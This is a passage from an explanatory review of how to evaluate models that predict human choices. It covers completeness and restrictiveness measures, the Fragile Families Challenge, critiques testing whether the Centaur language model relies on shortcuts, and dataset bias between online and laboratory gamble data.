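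In the third experiment, people made up eight coin flips that were supposed to look random, and the models predicted the eighth from the first seven. The theory was that people expect a run of heads to be followed by tails, or the reverse.

| Behaviour | Baseline error | Theory's error | Lowest achievable error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
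| Games, set A | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games, set B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Games, set C | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Imitating a coin | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The raw errors are misleading on their own. Most of prospect theory's error of 68.43 comes from students valuing the same lottery differently, so no formula based only on the prizes and their probabilities could do much better. With the coin flips, almost all of the error is unavoidable, but the theory still misses most of what can be predicted. In the 2019 version of the paper, Fudenberg and colleagues found that counting the heads so far captured about 60 per cent of the achievable improvement, several times as much as the theory did.

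A theory's completeness also shows how to improve it. If completeness is low, the theory misses patterns in its existing inputs, and if it is high, better predictions will have to come from new inputs. In the lottery data, sorting the students into three groups by their answers to a few of the lotteries lowered the lookup table's error from about 66 to about 55, although the two tests used somewhat different sets of answers. A theory that was nearly complete without the groups would be less complete once they became available as an input.

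Completeness also depends on which questions the experimenter asks. The theory of games is 97 per cent complete in set C, where one action stands out, and 68 per cent complete in sets A and B. Someone who had run only games like those in set C would have thought the theory needed almost no further work.

An average can also hide failures in a small part of the data. Measured by accuracy, the Hybrid model is 96 per cent complete relative to the network, but in some dilemmas between a person and a pet it predicted that most players would save the pet, although most saved the person.

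### Restrictiveness

A theory can also earn a high completeness score just by being flexible. A theory compatible with every possible pattern of choices would be fully complete on any data but would explain nothing. Tests on held-out data don't fully solve this problem, because they tend to favour increasingly flexible models as data sets grow (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020, *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*).

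Their remedy puts a number on one of Roberts and Pashler's questions, how much a theory rules out. They generate random data sets that respect only some basic conditions, and fit the theory to each one. Restrictiveness is

restrictiveness = (theory's average error on the invented data) / (baseline's average error on the same data)

A theory's restrictiveness is 0 if it can fit anything and 1 if it fits invented data no better than the baseline. An ideal theory is both restrictive and complete, meaning it fits what people do but would not have fit most of what they might have done.

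In the version published in 2026, Fudenberg and colleagues applied this to the 25 Zurich lotteries with only gains. They required each invented answer to lie between the lottery's two prizes, and the answers to be higher for lotteries with better prizes or better odds. They compared a three-parameter version of prospect theory to disappointment aversion, a two-parameter theory in which people particularly dislike outcomes worse than the sure payment they would have accepted instead.

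| Theory | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.27 | 0.47 |

Prospect theory removed 95 per cent of the avoidable error on the real answers, but it also removed about 72 per cent of the baseline's error on the invented ones. The difference is some evidence that the theory captures how people behave, but weaker evidence than the 95 per cent suggests. Disappointment aversion rules out more patterns of behaviour, including many that people actually show.

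Counting parameters would not have shown how flexible these models are. Prospect theory has only three, yet it can fit most sensible patterns of answers to simple lotteries. In the games, a model with one parameter and a model with two were almost equally restrictive. The method can also show which parameters are worth including. In prospect theory, the parameter for how people distort probabilities improved predictions a great deal for the flexibility it added, whereas another parameter mostly added flexibility.

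The result depends on what the analyst counts as a possible pattern of behaviour, and there is no single correct choice. Another objection is that few people hold prospect theory without also having views about plausible parameter values, for instance that people overweight small probabilities. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, therefore draws the parameters from a distribution based on earlier studies instead of fitting them to the data used for scoring. Prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it reaches when fitted, and disappointment aversion kept 3 per cent. With parameters drawn this way, prospect theory was also about as restrictive as disappointment aversion. This seems a fairer test of what researchers believe, though it is only as good as the earlier studies, and Einsiedler finds that their parameter values work better for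 gains than for losses.

The Hybrid model of the Moral Machine adds up utilities, so if putting a dog on the left makes players more likely to save the left side in one dilemma, it must do so in every dilemma. The model could not have fitted players who valued a dog beside a man but not beside a girl. A neural network could fit almost any such pattern with enough data. This makes it useful for estimating the ceiling, but also means that its high score is not evidence for any particular theory.

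### Predicting how children's lives turn out

All these measures need a credible estimate of the ceiling, which is much harder to get outside the laboratory. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, is a good example. It used a long-running study of children born around 2000 in large American cities, which included disproportionately many families with unmarried parents. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers data from the children's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams trained their models on the outcomes of some families, and the organisers withheld others for scoring.

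The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 0 for a model that always predicts the training average and 1 for perfect prediction. The comparison with the average matters for rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that only 6 per cent of families in the training data had been evicted, so a model that always predicted "no eviction" would have been right about 94 per cent of the time without using any information about the families. The same paper warns that even R² values are hard to compare between outcomes with very different base rates.

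The best R² for school grades was 0.19. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the other five outcomes were also hard to predict. The best entries did only modestly better than a linear regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

The regression's high completeness relative to the best entry does not show that it captured nearly everything predictable, because the best entry may itself have missed much of it. The teams had 12,942 features for each child but only 2,121 children with known grades to learn from. The Moral Machine network, with 42 inputs, needed roughly 100,000 judgements to overtake a simple model. A lookup table was impossible because even if each feature had only two possible values, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived.

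Lundberg and colleagues separate two possible reasons for the poor predictions, irreducible error and learning error. Irreducible error, the noise in Shmueli's formula, is the variation in outcomes among children with identical recorded features. Learning error combines Shmueli's bias and estimation variance. A better algorithm or more training cases can reduce learning error, but only a different task, such as one with new features or a shorter time horizon, can reduce irreducible error.

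To find out where the errors came from, the team interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted, and did not tell the main interviewer which these were. They found three sources of irreducible error:

- **Later events.** A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last measurement her father died and her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles took his online classes in the basement during the term in question, often playing video games, and got a grade average of 1.75 when the model had predicted 3.15.
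- **Things nobody measured.** Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning. Her average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04.
- **Coarse measurement.** Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest option, when the survey asked about her relationship with her mother. The survey had no way to record that the two of them physically fought. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

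The interviews make it easy to see why the predictions failed, but they don't show how much each source of error contributed. A family that knows the outcome can usually find an event to explain it, and other children may have lost a parent and kept up their grades. The researchers did not find a small set of extra questions that they thought would have improved the predictions much.

They also point out that recording more about each child would reduce the irreducible error but make the averages harder to learn from a limited number of children.

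Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, tested whether the Challenge had just picked six unusually difficult outcomes. They used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, training up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones the elaborate procedure typically did little better than a very simple one. The choice of outcomes or a lack of effort is therefore unlikely to explain the Challenge's results. But these models also learned from at most 2,121 families, so it remains unclear how much of the error is irreducible. The researchers have set aside another 2,121 families for a final test, but the combined data would still have fewer families than features.

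## Checking what a model's predictions rest on

A model can come close to the noise ceiling by relying on the wrong cues. The classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them used a shortcut, a statistical cue that yields correct predictions without the process the task was meant to measure. Testing on held-out data does not reveal a shortcut if the held-out cases contain the same cue.

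Centaur is a good model to practise on because critics have tested it in at least four ways. They removed information from its input, let it play whole experiments by itself, checked whether it has human limitations such as a short memory, and compared it with systems that nobody claims resemble people.

### How Centaur works

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters, trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. To get it to predict what people do next, they wrote out the records of the 160 psychology experiments in plain English. Each document in the resulting data set, Psych-101, describes one person's whole session: the instructions, then what the person saw on every trial, which key they pressed and what happened as a result.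 In one task, people decide whether to plant trees in one of two gardens, and learn from the points they earn which kinds of tree grow best in each.

Binz and colleagues left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained small add-ons called low-rank adapters. In each layer, the adapter adds a correction to the normal output:

Y = XW + α X L₁ L₂

X is the layer's input, W is its original weights, and α sets the size of the correction. L₁ and L₂ are long, thin matrices. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W has about 67 million entries, while L₁ and L₂, with a width of 8, have 131,072 in total. Across the whole model, the adapters increased the number of parameters by only 0.15 per cent. Training counted only errors in predicting people's responses, not errors in predicting the instructions.

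The team trained on 90 per cent of the participants and tested on the rest. Centaur predicted each choice from the text of the session up to that point. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the adapters and 0.56 for a collection of published cognitive models, including prospect theory and several models of learning from reward. The geometric mean of the probabilities Centaur gave to people's actual choices was therefore about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the cognitive models. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments for which the team had a cognitive model.

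For each experiment, Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all the training participants, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the earlier part of their session. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, note that psychologists typically fit cognitive models to each participant separately, so sharing parameters puts these models at a disadvantage. Some of the gap between 0.44 and 0.56 may therefore reflect differences between people that the cognitive models could not capture.

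Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from its training data, Psych-101. One was a new version of the two-step task, with magic carpets instead of rockets. In the rocket version, which was in Psych-101, people choose between two rockets, each of which flies to its own planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet the rest of the time. There they choose between two aliens, whose chances of having treasure drift over time. Suppose someone takes the first rocket, lands on the planet it reaches less often and finds treasure. A person who simply repeats what worked (model-free learning) will take the same rocket again. A person who plans (model-based learning) will take the other one, because it usually goes to the planet where the treasure was.

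Another test was a three-armed bandit task, in which people repeatedly choose among three options with unknown payoffs. A third used logic problems based on the American law school entrance exam.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three-armed bandit | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
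| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Guessing evenly among three options scores 1.10, so the cognitive model in the bandit test barely predicted anything. Its parameters came from a task with two options. Centaur's lead over Llama is therefore more informative in this test than its lead over the cognitive model. Psych-101 did include bandits with two options and with more than three.

### Taking information away

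Researchers can check for a shortcut by deleting the information a person would need to do the task. If the predictions stay good, the model must be basing them on something else.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tried this on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. They altered the text in three ways:

- deleting the instructions but keeping the record of every trial
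- replacing the instructions with an order to press J every time, whatever came before or after
- deleting everything except the participant's key presses

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, and Llama on two, when the instructions were missing or misleading. When it was given only the key presses, it beat the cognitive models on two tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses. But Centaur's predictions were most accurate with the full text on all four tasks, so it was using some of what they had deleted.

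The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it looks. If a record shows that a participant pressed both keys many times, anyone predicting that participant's next key press would be right to ignore an order to press J. The record of each trial also describes the trees, the garden and the points, so much of the task is clear even without instructions.

The result with key presses alone is harder to dismiss. Still, a good predictor should be able to use past choices, because someone who has found the better of two slot machines tends to keep playing it.

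In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compared Centaur to an overprepared student who learns tricks for guessing exam answers, which nobody notices as long as new exams allow the same tricks. This fits better than the article's description of the problem as memorising the training data, because Centaur had never seen the test participants. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, said that four tasks did not refute Centaur's broader programme, but that Liu and Ding had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

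Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu had run a similar test earlier, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025). They reported that Centaur beat the cognitive models even with no task in its input, and did worse on other tasks when they removed the choice history. They attribute much of Centaur's advantage to sequential dependencies, the ways one choice predicts the next.

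Neither study separates two possibilities. A model might ignore everything but past choices, or it might use the rest of the text whenever it is there. Oh and Gobet designed a test for this, using the small Centaur-like models they had trained themselves. They treat each prediction as

P(next choice | instructions, stimuli, feedback, past choices)

The strongest version of the shortcut claim is that the instructions, stimuli and feedback add nothing once the model has the past choices. A weaker version is that the model needs the layout of the text, to identify where a choice belongs, but not its content. Oh and Gobet tested the weaker version by keeping the layout and past choices but replacing the specific stimuli and outcomes with generic placeholders. Across about thirty experiments, this removed 75.7 per cent of what they call the models' learned information and brought their performance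 below chance. Shuffling the trials made no difference in a task whose trials were independent, but it did in one where earlier responses determined what came next.

This is good evidence against both versions of the claim for those models. The 75.7 per cent figure is probably too high, though. A model that only lacked information should perform at roughly chance, so one that does worse than chance must also have been misled, most likely because text full of placeholders is unlike anything in its training data. All tests that delete parts of the input have this problem to some degree.

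*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on nine published studies of how programmers read code. Centaur predicted the programmers' answers better than Llama did in seven of the nine, with an average score of 1.63 against 1.85 (lower is better). The team then deleted the code, the task description and the person's earlier answers in every combination. In five of the studies, predictions became much worse without the code but changed little without the task description or the earlier answers.

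Centaur's lead over Llama was 0.17 standard deviations with the full text. It rose to 0.43 without the earlier answers, and fell to 0.13 without either the code or the description. Centaur therefore relied less than Llama on past answers and made more use of information about the task. But its lead also grew sharply when the team deleted all of the text, probably because training on Psych-101 had taught it to expect single-character answers, so some of the gain from training on human choices comes from learning the format of an answer.

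Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, asked whether a model can use what is particular to one person. Psych-101 doesn't follow the same people from one experiment to another, so they collected a new data set, Cross-Psych-101, in which 591 people each did several of twelve tasks and made 261,551 decisions in total. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. When it predicted choices in bandit tasks from behaviour in a different kind of task, it scored 0.787, compared with 0.828 for a Centaur-style model built on the same base (lower is better). The gains depended on the earlier behaviour coming from the same person, so the model was not just benefiting from extra text about psychology experiments. The gains are small, however, and don't show which traits carry over.

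### Letting the model act alone

All these scores come from predicting one choice at a time, given the person's real earlier choices. Even a model that learns nothing can score well on such a test.

Imagine a participant who plays two slot machines for 100 trials. For the first 50, machine A pays out 80 per cent of the time and machine B 20 per cent, and then the odds swap without warning. The participant plays A up to trial 55, realises that something has changed, and plays B from then on. Now take a repetition model, whose only rule is that people repeat their last choice with probability p. It has nothing to copy on the first trial, so it makes 99 predictions, and 98 of them are right. The best value of p is 98/99, or about 0.99, which gives an average negative log-likelihood of

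(98 × 0.010 + 1 × 4.6) / 99 ≈ 0.06

These predictions are nearly perfect. The only wrong one is for the trial on which the participant switched, and experimenters use this task to study such switches.

In an open-loop test, the model produces the whole sequence of choices from its own earlier choices. The repetition model starts on A or B at random and has a one in 99 chance of switching machines on each trial, whatever it wins. More than a third of its runs never switch. The other runs are no more likely to switch just after the odds swap than at any other time.

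A model that learns from rewards does much better at this. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, each machine has a value, which moves part of the way towards every new result:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Namazova and colleagues set the starting values and α to 0.5, and multiplied the difference in values by 2.5 before turning it into a probability. Two wins on A raise its value to 0.875, and the model then plays A again 72 per cent of the time. A loss then cuts the value to 0.44 and the probability to 46 per cent.

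The data for the reversal task came from a simulated learner, the Rescorla–Wagner model. Centaur predicted this learner's choices better than Llama did, but when Centaur played the task alone, its response to the swap in payoffs was weaker and varied a great deal between runs. In some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama played more like the Rescorla–Wagner model. Because the data were simulated, these results don't directly show how far Centaur is from people, though people do reverse their choices within several trials of such a swap.

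They used human data for the other two tasks. One was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Psych-101 did not include. In this test, people work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule then changes without notice. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A specialised cognitive model was better than Centaur at predicting people's choices and at doing the task as they did.

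The other was the horizon task, which produced the most interesting disagreement because Binz and colleagues had also tested Centaur on it. Participants are told which of two slot machines to play for the first four rounds, and then make either one or six free choices. With six, it makes sense to try the machine they know less about, because they can use what they learn in later choices. People do this, and they choose the better machine more often as the game goes on.

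When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play the task alone, it earned an average of 54.12 points and people earned 52.78, a difference within the three points they had decided to count as equivalent. They also estimated an information bonus, which measures how strongly a player favours the less familiar machine, and found similar levels in Centaur and in people. Namazova and colleagues plotted how often the player chose the better machine, separately for short and long games and for each number of choices left. Centaur did not show the difference between short and long games that people showed, and its choices did not improve within the long games the way people's did.

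Both results can be correct. If one player picks the better machine 60, 66, 72, 76, 80 and 84 per cent of the time over the six free choices, and another picks it 73 per cent of the time on every choice, they will earn the same on average, but only the first has moved from exploring to using what they learned. Likewise, a model that sought information equally in short and long games could have a humanlike bonus on average and still fail to reproduce the effect of the horizon. Namazova and colleagues' measure is the more demanding one here, because the experiment varies the number of remaining choices to see how people respond.

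Centaur did better in two other open-loop tests by Binz and colleagues. In the two-step task, its runs ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based learning, with a similar spread to that of human participants. In four economic games, it predicted other people's moves 64 per cent of the time, but those of an artificial player only 35 per cent of the time, and people had shown a similar difference. (Live Science reported the 64 per cent as Centaur's accuracy across psychological experiments in general.)

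Open-loop tests matter most to researchers who want to use Centaur in place of participants, for example to try out an experiment before paying people to take part, as Binz and colleagues suggest. Such a simulator wouldn't have to explain behaviour, and Namazova and colleagues compare it to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But a simulator does have to produce the effects that experimenters are looking for, and on this evidence Centaur doesn't do so reliably enough.

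### Looking for human limits

Another approach is to test a model under conditions where people would fail. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests, a concept they take from the philosophy of statistics. Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of exposing the claim's flaws, according to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, an Error Statistics blog post about earlier work by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues.

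The post gives an example from vision. People and neural networks learn from examples to classify objects whose category depends on how their parts are arranged, such as one part above another. Both do well on new objects. When the experimenters swap the positions of the parts, people usually put the altered object in a different category, but the network does not, which suggests that it learned to recognise the parts and ignore their arrangement. Testing on more objects of the original kind would never have revealed this.

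In a comment below the post, Bowers describes similar tests of Centaur. People can repeat back about seven digits after hearing or seeing them once, but Centaur could often recall 256. In a reaction-time task, it gave accurate responses in one millisecond, or in any other time the researchers asked for. It can do this because it has the whole session in its input, nothing makes it forget, and a response time is just another number in the text. Bowers and colleagues conclude that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human cognition.

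According to Bowers, *Nature* declined to publish their commentary. The editor wrote that the exchange did not justify publication because Centaur's creators had acknowledged that it is not a theory, and that nobody should expect it to "replicate in extreme situations". Bowers replied that it is not extreme to expect a model of human short-term memory to have a limited short-term memory. Another journal, *eLife*, objected that the criticism depended on one result that could change with different training data.

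Someone who uses Centaur to predict choices in experiments like those in Psych-101 need not worry that it can recall 256 digits, because no participant will. This does matter for the claim that Centaur chooses the way people do. Memory limits are part of the reason for people's choices in many of these experiments, so if Centaur predicts those choices without having the limits, it must do so differently. The smaller model CORE does include forgetting.

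### Comparing it with systems nobody calls humanlike

If a system that obviously works differently from people gets the same score as Centaur, the score can't be much evidence that Centaur works like people. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to show this for the two-step task. They gave five general language models, none trained on Psych-101, a file describing the task's reward scheme. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.54, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o about 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.56 and DeepSeek-R1 0.58. Centaur's published score was 0.51, and the cognitive model's was 0.61.

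Da Pelo and colleagues say that the hosted models' scores are not strictly comparable with Centaur's. They couldn't read off the probabilities that the hosted models gave to each option, so they asked for every decision 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the human choice. They also had only 300 decisions. Llama 4 Maverick's deficit was not statistically significant, but in a sample this small that doesn't show that it performed equally well.

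The paper's own control test revealed a more serious problem. Without the current trial's reward in the file, Maverick's score worsened to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Participants don't know the reward before they choose, and Centaur isn't given it either, so the general models' good scores seem to depend on information that participants did not have. The repetition model is more convincing evidence for the same argument, since it comes close to a perfect score in the reversal example without extra information.

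Da Pelo and colleagues also graded Centaur against the standard theory of how people do the two-step task, which has four requirements: learning bit by bit from feedback, planning with the transition probabilities, keeping information in mind between a choice and its outcome, and having a limited memory. They credited Centaur only with keeping information in mind. After they added points for breadth and for matching human choices, its overall plausibility score was 0.42 out of 1, ranging from 0.32 to 0.51 under different weights. This is a reasonable way to define "works like a person", but it assumes the standard theory is correct. If the theory is wrong, a model could lose points for working the way people actually do.

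### Response times and brain scans

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur against response times as well as choices. By Hick's law, people take longer to respond when a choice is more uncertain. The uncertainty of a prediction can be measured by its entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0.69 for two equally likely options and 0.33 when one of the two has a probability of 0.9. The team collected nearly four million response times and predicted them from the entropy of each model's predictions. Centaur's entropies accounted for 87 per cent of the variance, compared with 77 per cent for the cognitive models and 75 per cent for Llama. These figures are a conditional R², which includes variance from differences between groups in the data that the regression estimates separately. The gaps between the models are therefore more informative than the 87 per cent.

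Da Pelo and colleagues answer that the response-time result repeats the result about choices. The entropy comes entirely from the predicted probabilities, so a model that got people's choice probabilities exactly right would predict their response times as well as Hick's law allows, however it arrived at those probabilities. This seems correct. The finding confirms that Centaur's probabilities are good and shows that people slow down when a choice is close, but it doesn't show how Centaur arrives at its probabilities.

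The team used brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they trained a separate regression to predict activity from Centaur's internal numbers at the same point in the task, and tested it on held-back scans. The predictions were better than those based on Llama's numbers. In a second data set, where five people read sentences, the improvement in correlation was only 0.007, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.0002 to 0.013.

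Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, think that calling Centaur "more aligned" with the brain is too strong. Both the brain and the model contain information about the task, such as which option was just rewarded, and a regression can pick up this shared information even if they process it in completely different ways. Centaur may beat Llama just because it predicts behaviour better. Da Pelo and colleagues got general language models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions that correlated highly with people's, but they had first shown the models an example of such a pattern, which makes this a different and easier test.

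### A theory or a tool

Orr and colleagues have a deeper objection, which would stand even if Centaur had passed every test. They hold that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms. The psychologist Allen Newell called for unified theories of this kind, and the best-known attempts are ACT-R and Soar, computer models that use one set of mental components, such as memories and rules, for many different tasks. Every serious theory rules out some behaviour, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes, or better recall of long word lists than short ones. Centaur's method would probably fit data from creatures that behaved in these ways as well as it fits human data. If Centaur had predicted badly, nobody would know whether the fault lay in the training data, the adapters, the architecture or one of the 70 billion parameters. Orr and colleagues therefore conclude that Centaur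 "isn't even wrong", a phrase they take from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

This argument is similar to the one about restrictiveness, and it is convincing about the method. The trained model differs because it makes definite predictions, and the card-sorting results show that some of them are wrong. However, it contains no assumption about people that a researcher could drop in response to those errors.

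Some of Orr and colleagues' other points are less persuasive. They calculate that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data, but its developers fitted only the adapters to those choices, or about ten parameters per choice. However, Orr and colleagues were right to suspect that a much smaller model might be enough. Oh and Gobet later matched their own reproduction of Centaur with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, after giving the smaller model wider adapters.

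They also point out that Centaur reads a description of an experiment that people did on a screen, often with pictures and time pressure. They suggest giving people the text version too, to see whether their behaviour changes. This would be useful because any difference would show how much the translation into text had changed the task.

In their published paper, Binz and colleagues leave turning Centaur into a unified theory to future research, though an earlier version presented it as the first real unified model of human cognition, according to Orr and colleagues. Binz and colleagues also present Centaur as a tool for building theories, and used it to find choices that a simple, readable model had missed. For that purpose it doesn't matter much whether Centaur works like a person, as long as its predictions rest on information the participants had.

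Oh and Gobet likewise think that models of this kind are best used to estimate the noise ceiling of an experiment, but they found that this works only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. On Psych-101, all fourteen of their models beat the best language model without such training, but only three did on eighteen experiments from a newer collection, Psych-201. The eight models they compared most closely had almost the same scores on Psych-101 (0.509 to 0.537), but their scores on the new experiments ranged from 0.788 to 1.033.

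## Testing predictions when conditions change

Oh and Gobet's eight models look interchangeable when compared only on held-out choices from Psych-101. A random split puts the same kinds of question, answered by the same sort of people for the same pay, into both the training data and the held-out data, so a good score shows only that the model can predict choices made under the same conditions.

The score also depends on the mix of problems. A model's average error is a weighted sum:

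average error = Σ (share of each type of problem) × (error on that type)

Suppose 2 per cent of the gambles in an experiment involve large losses. Model A has an error of 1 on ordinary gambles and 9 on large losses, while model B has an error of 1.2 on both. A's average error is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 9 = 1.16, so A looks slightly better. In a new experiment where half the gambles involve large losses, A's average error is 5 and B's is still 1.2.

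Conditions can change in at least three ways. The people can be new, for example when a researcher fits a model to students and applies it to pensioners. The problems can be new, as they were for Centaur in the magic-carpet and three-armed bandit tests. Or someone can intervene, for instance by showing people the result of each gamble, and ask what difference that makes.

Predicting the effect of an intervention means predicting a difference in behaviour, which ordinary accuracy scores barely measure. For example, 60 per cent of people might accept a gamble without seeing results and 63 per cent might accept it when they see them. A model that predicts 60 per cent in both cases would be off by at most three points, so it would get an excellent score even though it missed the whole effect.

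### Theories written as neural networks

Choices between gambles are a good place to study such changes, because several groups have collected large data sets in nearly the same format. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced the largest of these, choices13k, with 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

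Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues analysed 9,831 of these problems in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They left out gambles with unknown odds and trials without feedback. The largest earlier data set had fewer than 300 problems.

They began with the form of existing theories. In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is

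V = Σ u(xᵢ) × pᵢ

where xᵢ is a prize, pᵢ is its probability and u is the utility function. Prospect theory replaces pᵢ with a weight π(pᵢ), which can inflate small probabilities. Theorists usually propose a formula for u or π and estimate one or two parameters. Peterson and colleagues let a neural network learn the shape of each curve, and fixed the rest of the network so that it multiplied and added as the theory requires.

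They then relaxed the constraints step by step. One network could combine prizes and probabilities in any way but had to value each gamble separately. The freest network, which they called context-dependent, received both gambles at once and could learn any pattern. If a freer network predicts unseen problems better, people are probably violating the constraint it lacks.

| Model | What it allows | Accuracy |
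|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | any utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | any utility function and any weighting of probabilities | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent network | any pattern in the two gambles | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | two utility functions and two weightings, blended differently for each problem | 84.15% |

Accuracy here is the share of problems in which the model and the majority of participants favoured the same gamble. The biggest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. With only as much data as earlier experiments had, the networks predicted worse than theorists' formulas. None of 21 other published theories beat prospect theory on the full data.

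The last model in the table is the theory this exercise produced. It mixes two utility functions, one symmetric and one loss-averse, and two probability weightings, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that inflates small ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set the proportions of each mix. For example, if the symmetric function values a loss of 100 at −100 and the loss-averse one at −200, a weight of 0.7 on the loss-averse function gives −170. The best predictors of which utility function the model used were the largest and smallest outcomes and how much the outcomes varied.

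The model treats dominated gambles separately. A 50 per cent chance of $20 dominates a 40 per cent chance of $20, because it is better whatever a person's attitude to risk. When one gamble dominates the other, the model skips the calculation and predicts that a fixed share of people, learned from the data, will choose the worse gamble.

Peterson and colleagues repeated their main findings with 1,000 new problems and new participants. The new participants also came from an online platform.

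### Online workers and laboratory students

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared choices13k with CPC15, a laboratory data set in which 446 students at two Israeli universities faced 150 problems of the same kind. They trained models on one data set and tested them on the other. Because 150 problems are too few to train a neural network, they trained the CPC15 network first on artificial choices generated by BEAST, a psychological model, and then on the students' choices.

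The table gives each model's typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of its mean squared error on test problems.

| Model | Laboratory choices | Online choices |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, fitted to laboratory data | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Network trained on laboratory data | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| Network trained on online data | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Network trained on BEAST, then online data | 11.7 | 10.0 |
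| Laboratory network with added noise | 12.0 | 12.4 |

The networks trained online did well on new online problems, so they had not simply memorised their training data. They did worse on the students, and the network trained on laboratory data had more than twice as much error on the online workers as on the students. Thomas and colleagues call this dataset bias.

The online workers' choices were closer to an even split than the students'. When one gamble dominated the other, usually 84 to 100 per cent of the students chose the better one, compared with 62 to 97 per cent of the online workers. The network trained on the online choices never made extreme predictions.

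Thomas and colleagues tested whether noisier decisions could account for the gap. In their model, some online workers guess at random and the rest choose like the students but less consistently. For the second group, the model converts the laboratory network's prediction, p, to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and multiplies the result by a factor below one, which moves the prediction towards 50 per cent. They estimated that 27.6 per cent of workers guessed and that the factor was 0.62.

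If the laboratory network predicts that 95 per cent of people will take the better gamble, the log-odds are 2.94. Multiplied by 0.62, they fall to about 1.84, which corresponds to 86 per cent. Adding the guessers gives

0.724 × 0.86 + 0.276 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76

so the model expects 76 per cent of online workers to take it. This correction closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory network and the networks trained online. It also made predictions for the students worse, as it should if the extra noise was peculiar to the online workers.

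Thomas and colleagues estimated the correction's two numbers from the online data, so it was not a forecast. Nobody observed the workers guessing, and the studies also differed in other ways, since the students lived in another country and made 25 choices per problem, while the online workers made 10. It is also unclear whether the laboratory is the better guide to people in general. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that laboratory participants also often fail to follow instructions, and in one comparison Mechanical Turk workers passed an attention check more often.

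Still, the result matters for the mixture of theories, which uses a fixed probability for dominated gambles. Problems with a dominated gamble make up 16 per cent of choices13k. If some workers were clicking at random, that fixed probability partly reflects behaviour specific to the website. Thomas and colleagues did not test the mixture of theories on the students, so its idea that loss aversion depends on the problem may well still hold.

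### Combining a theory with machine learning

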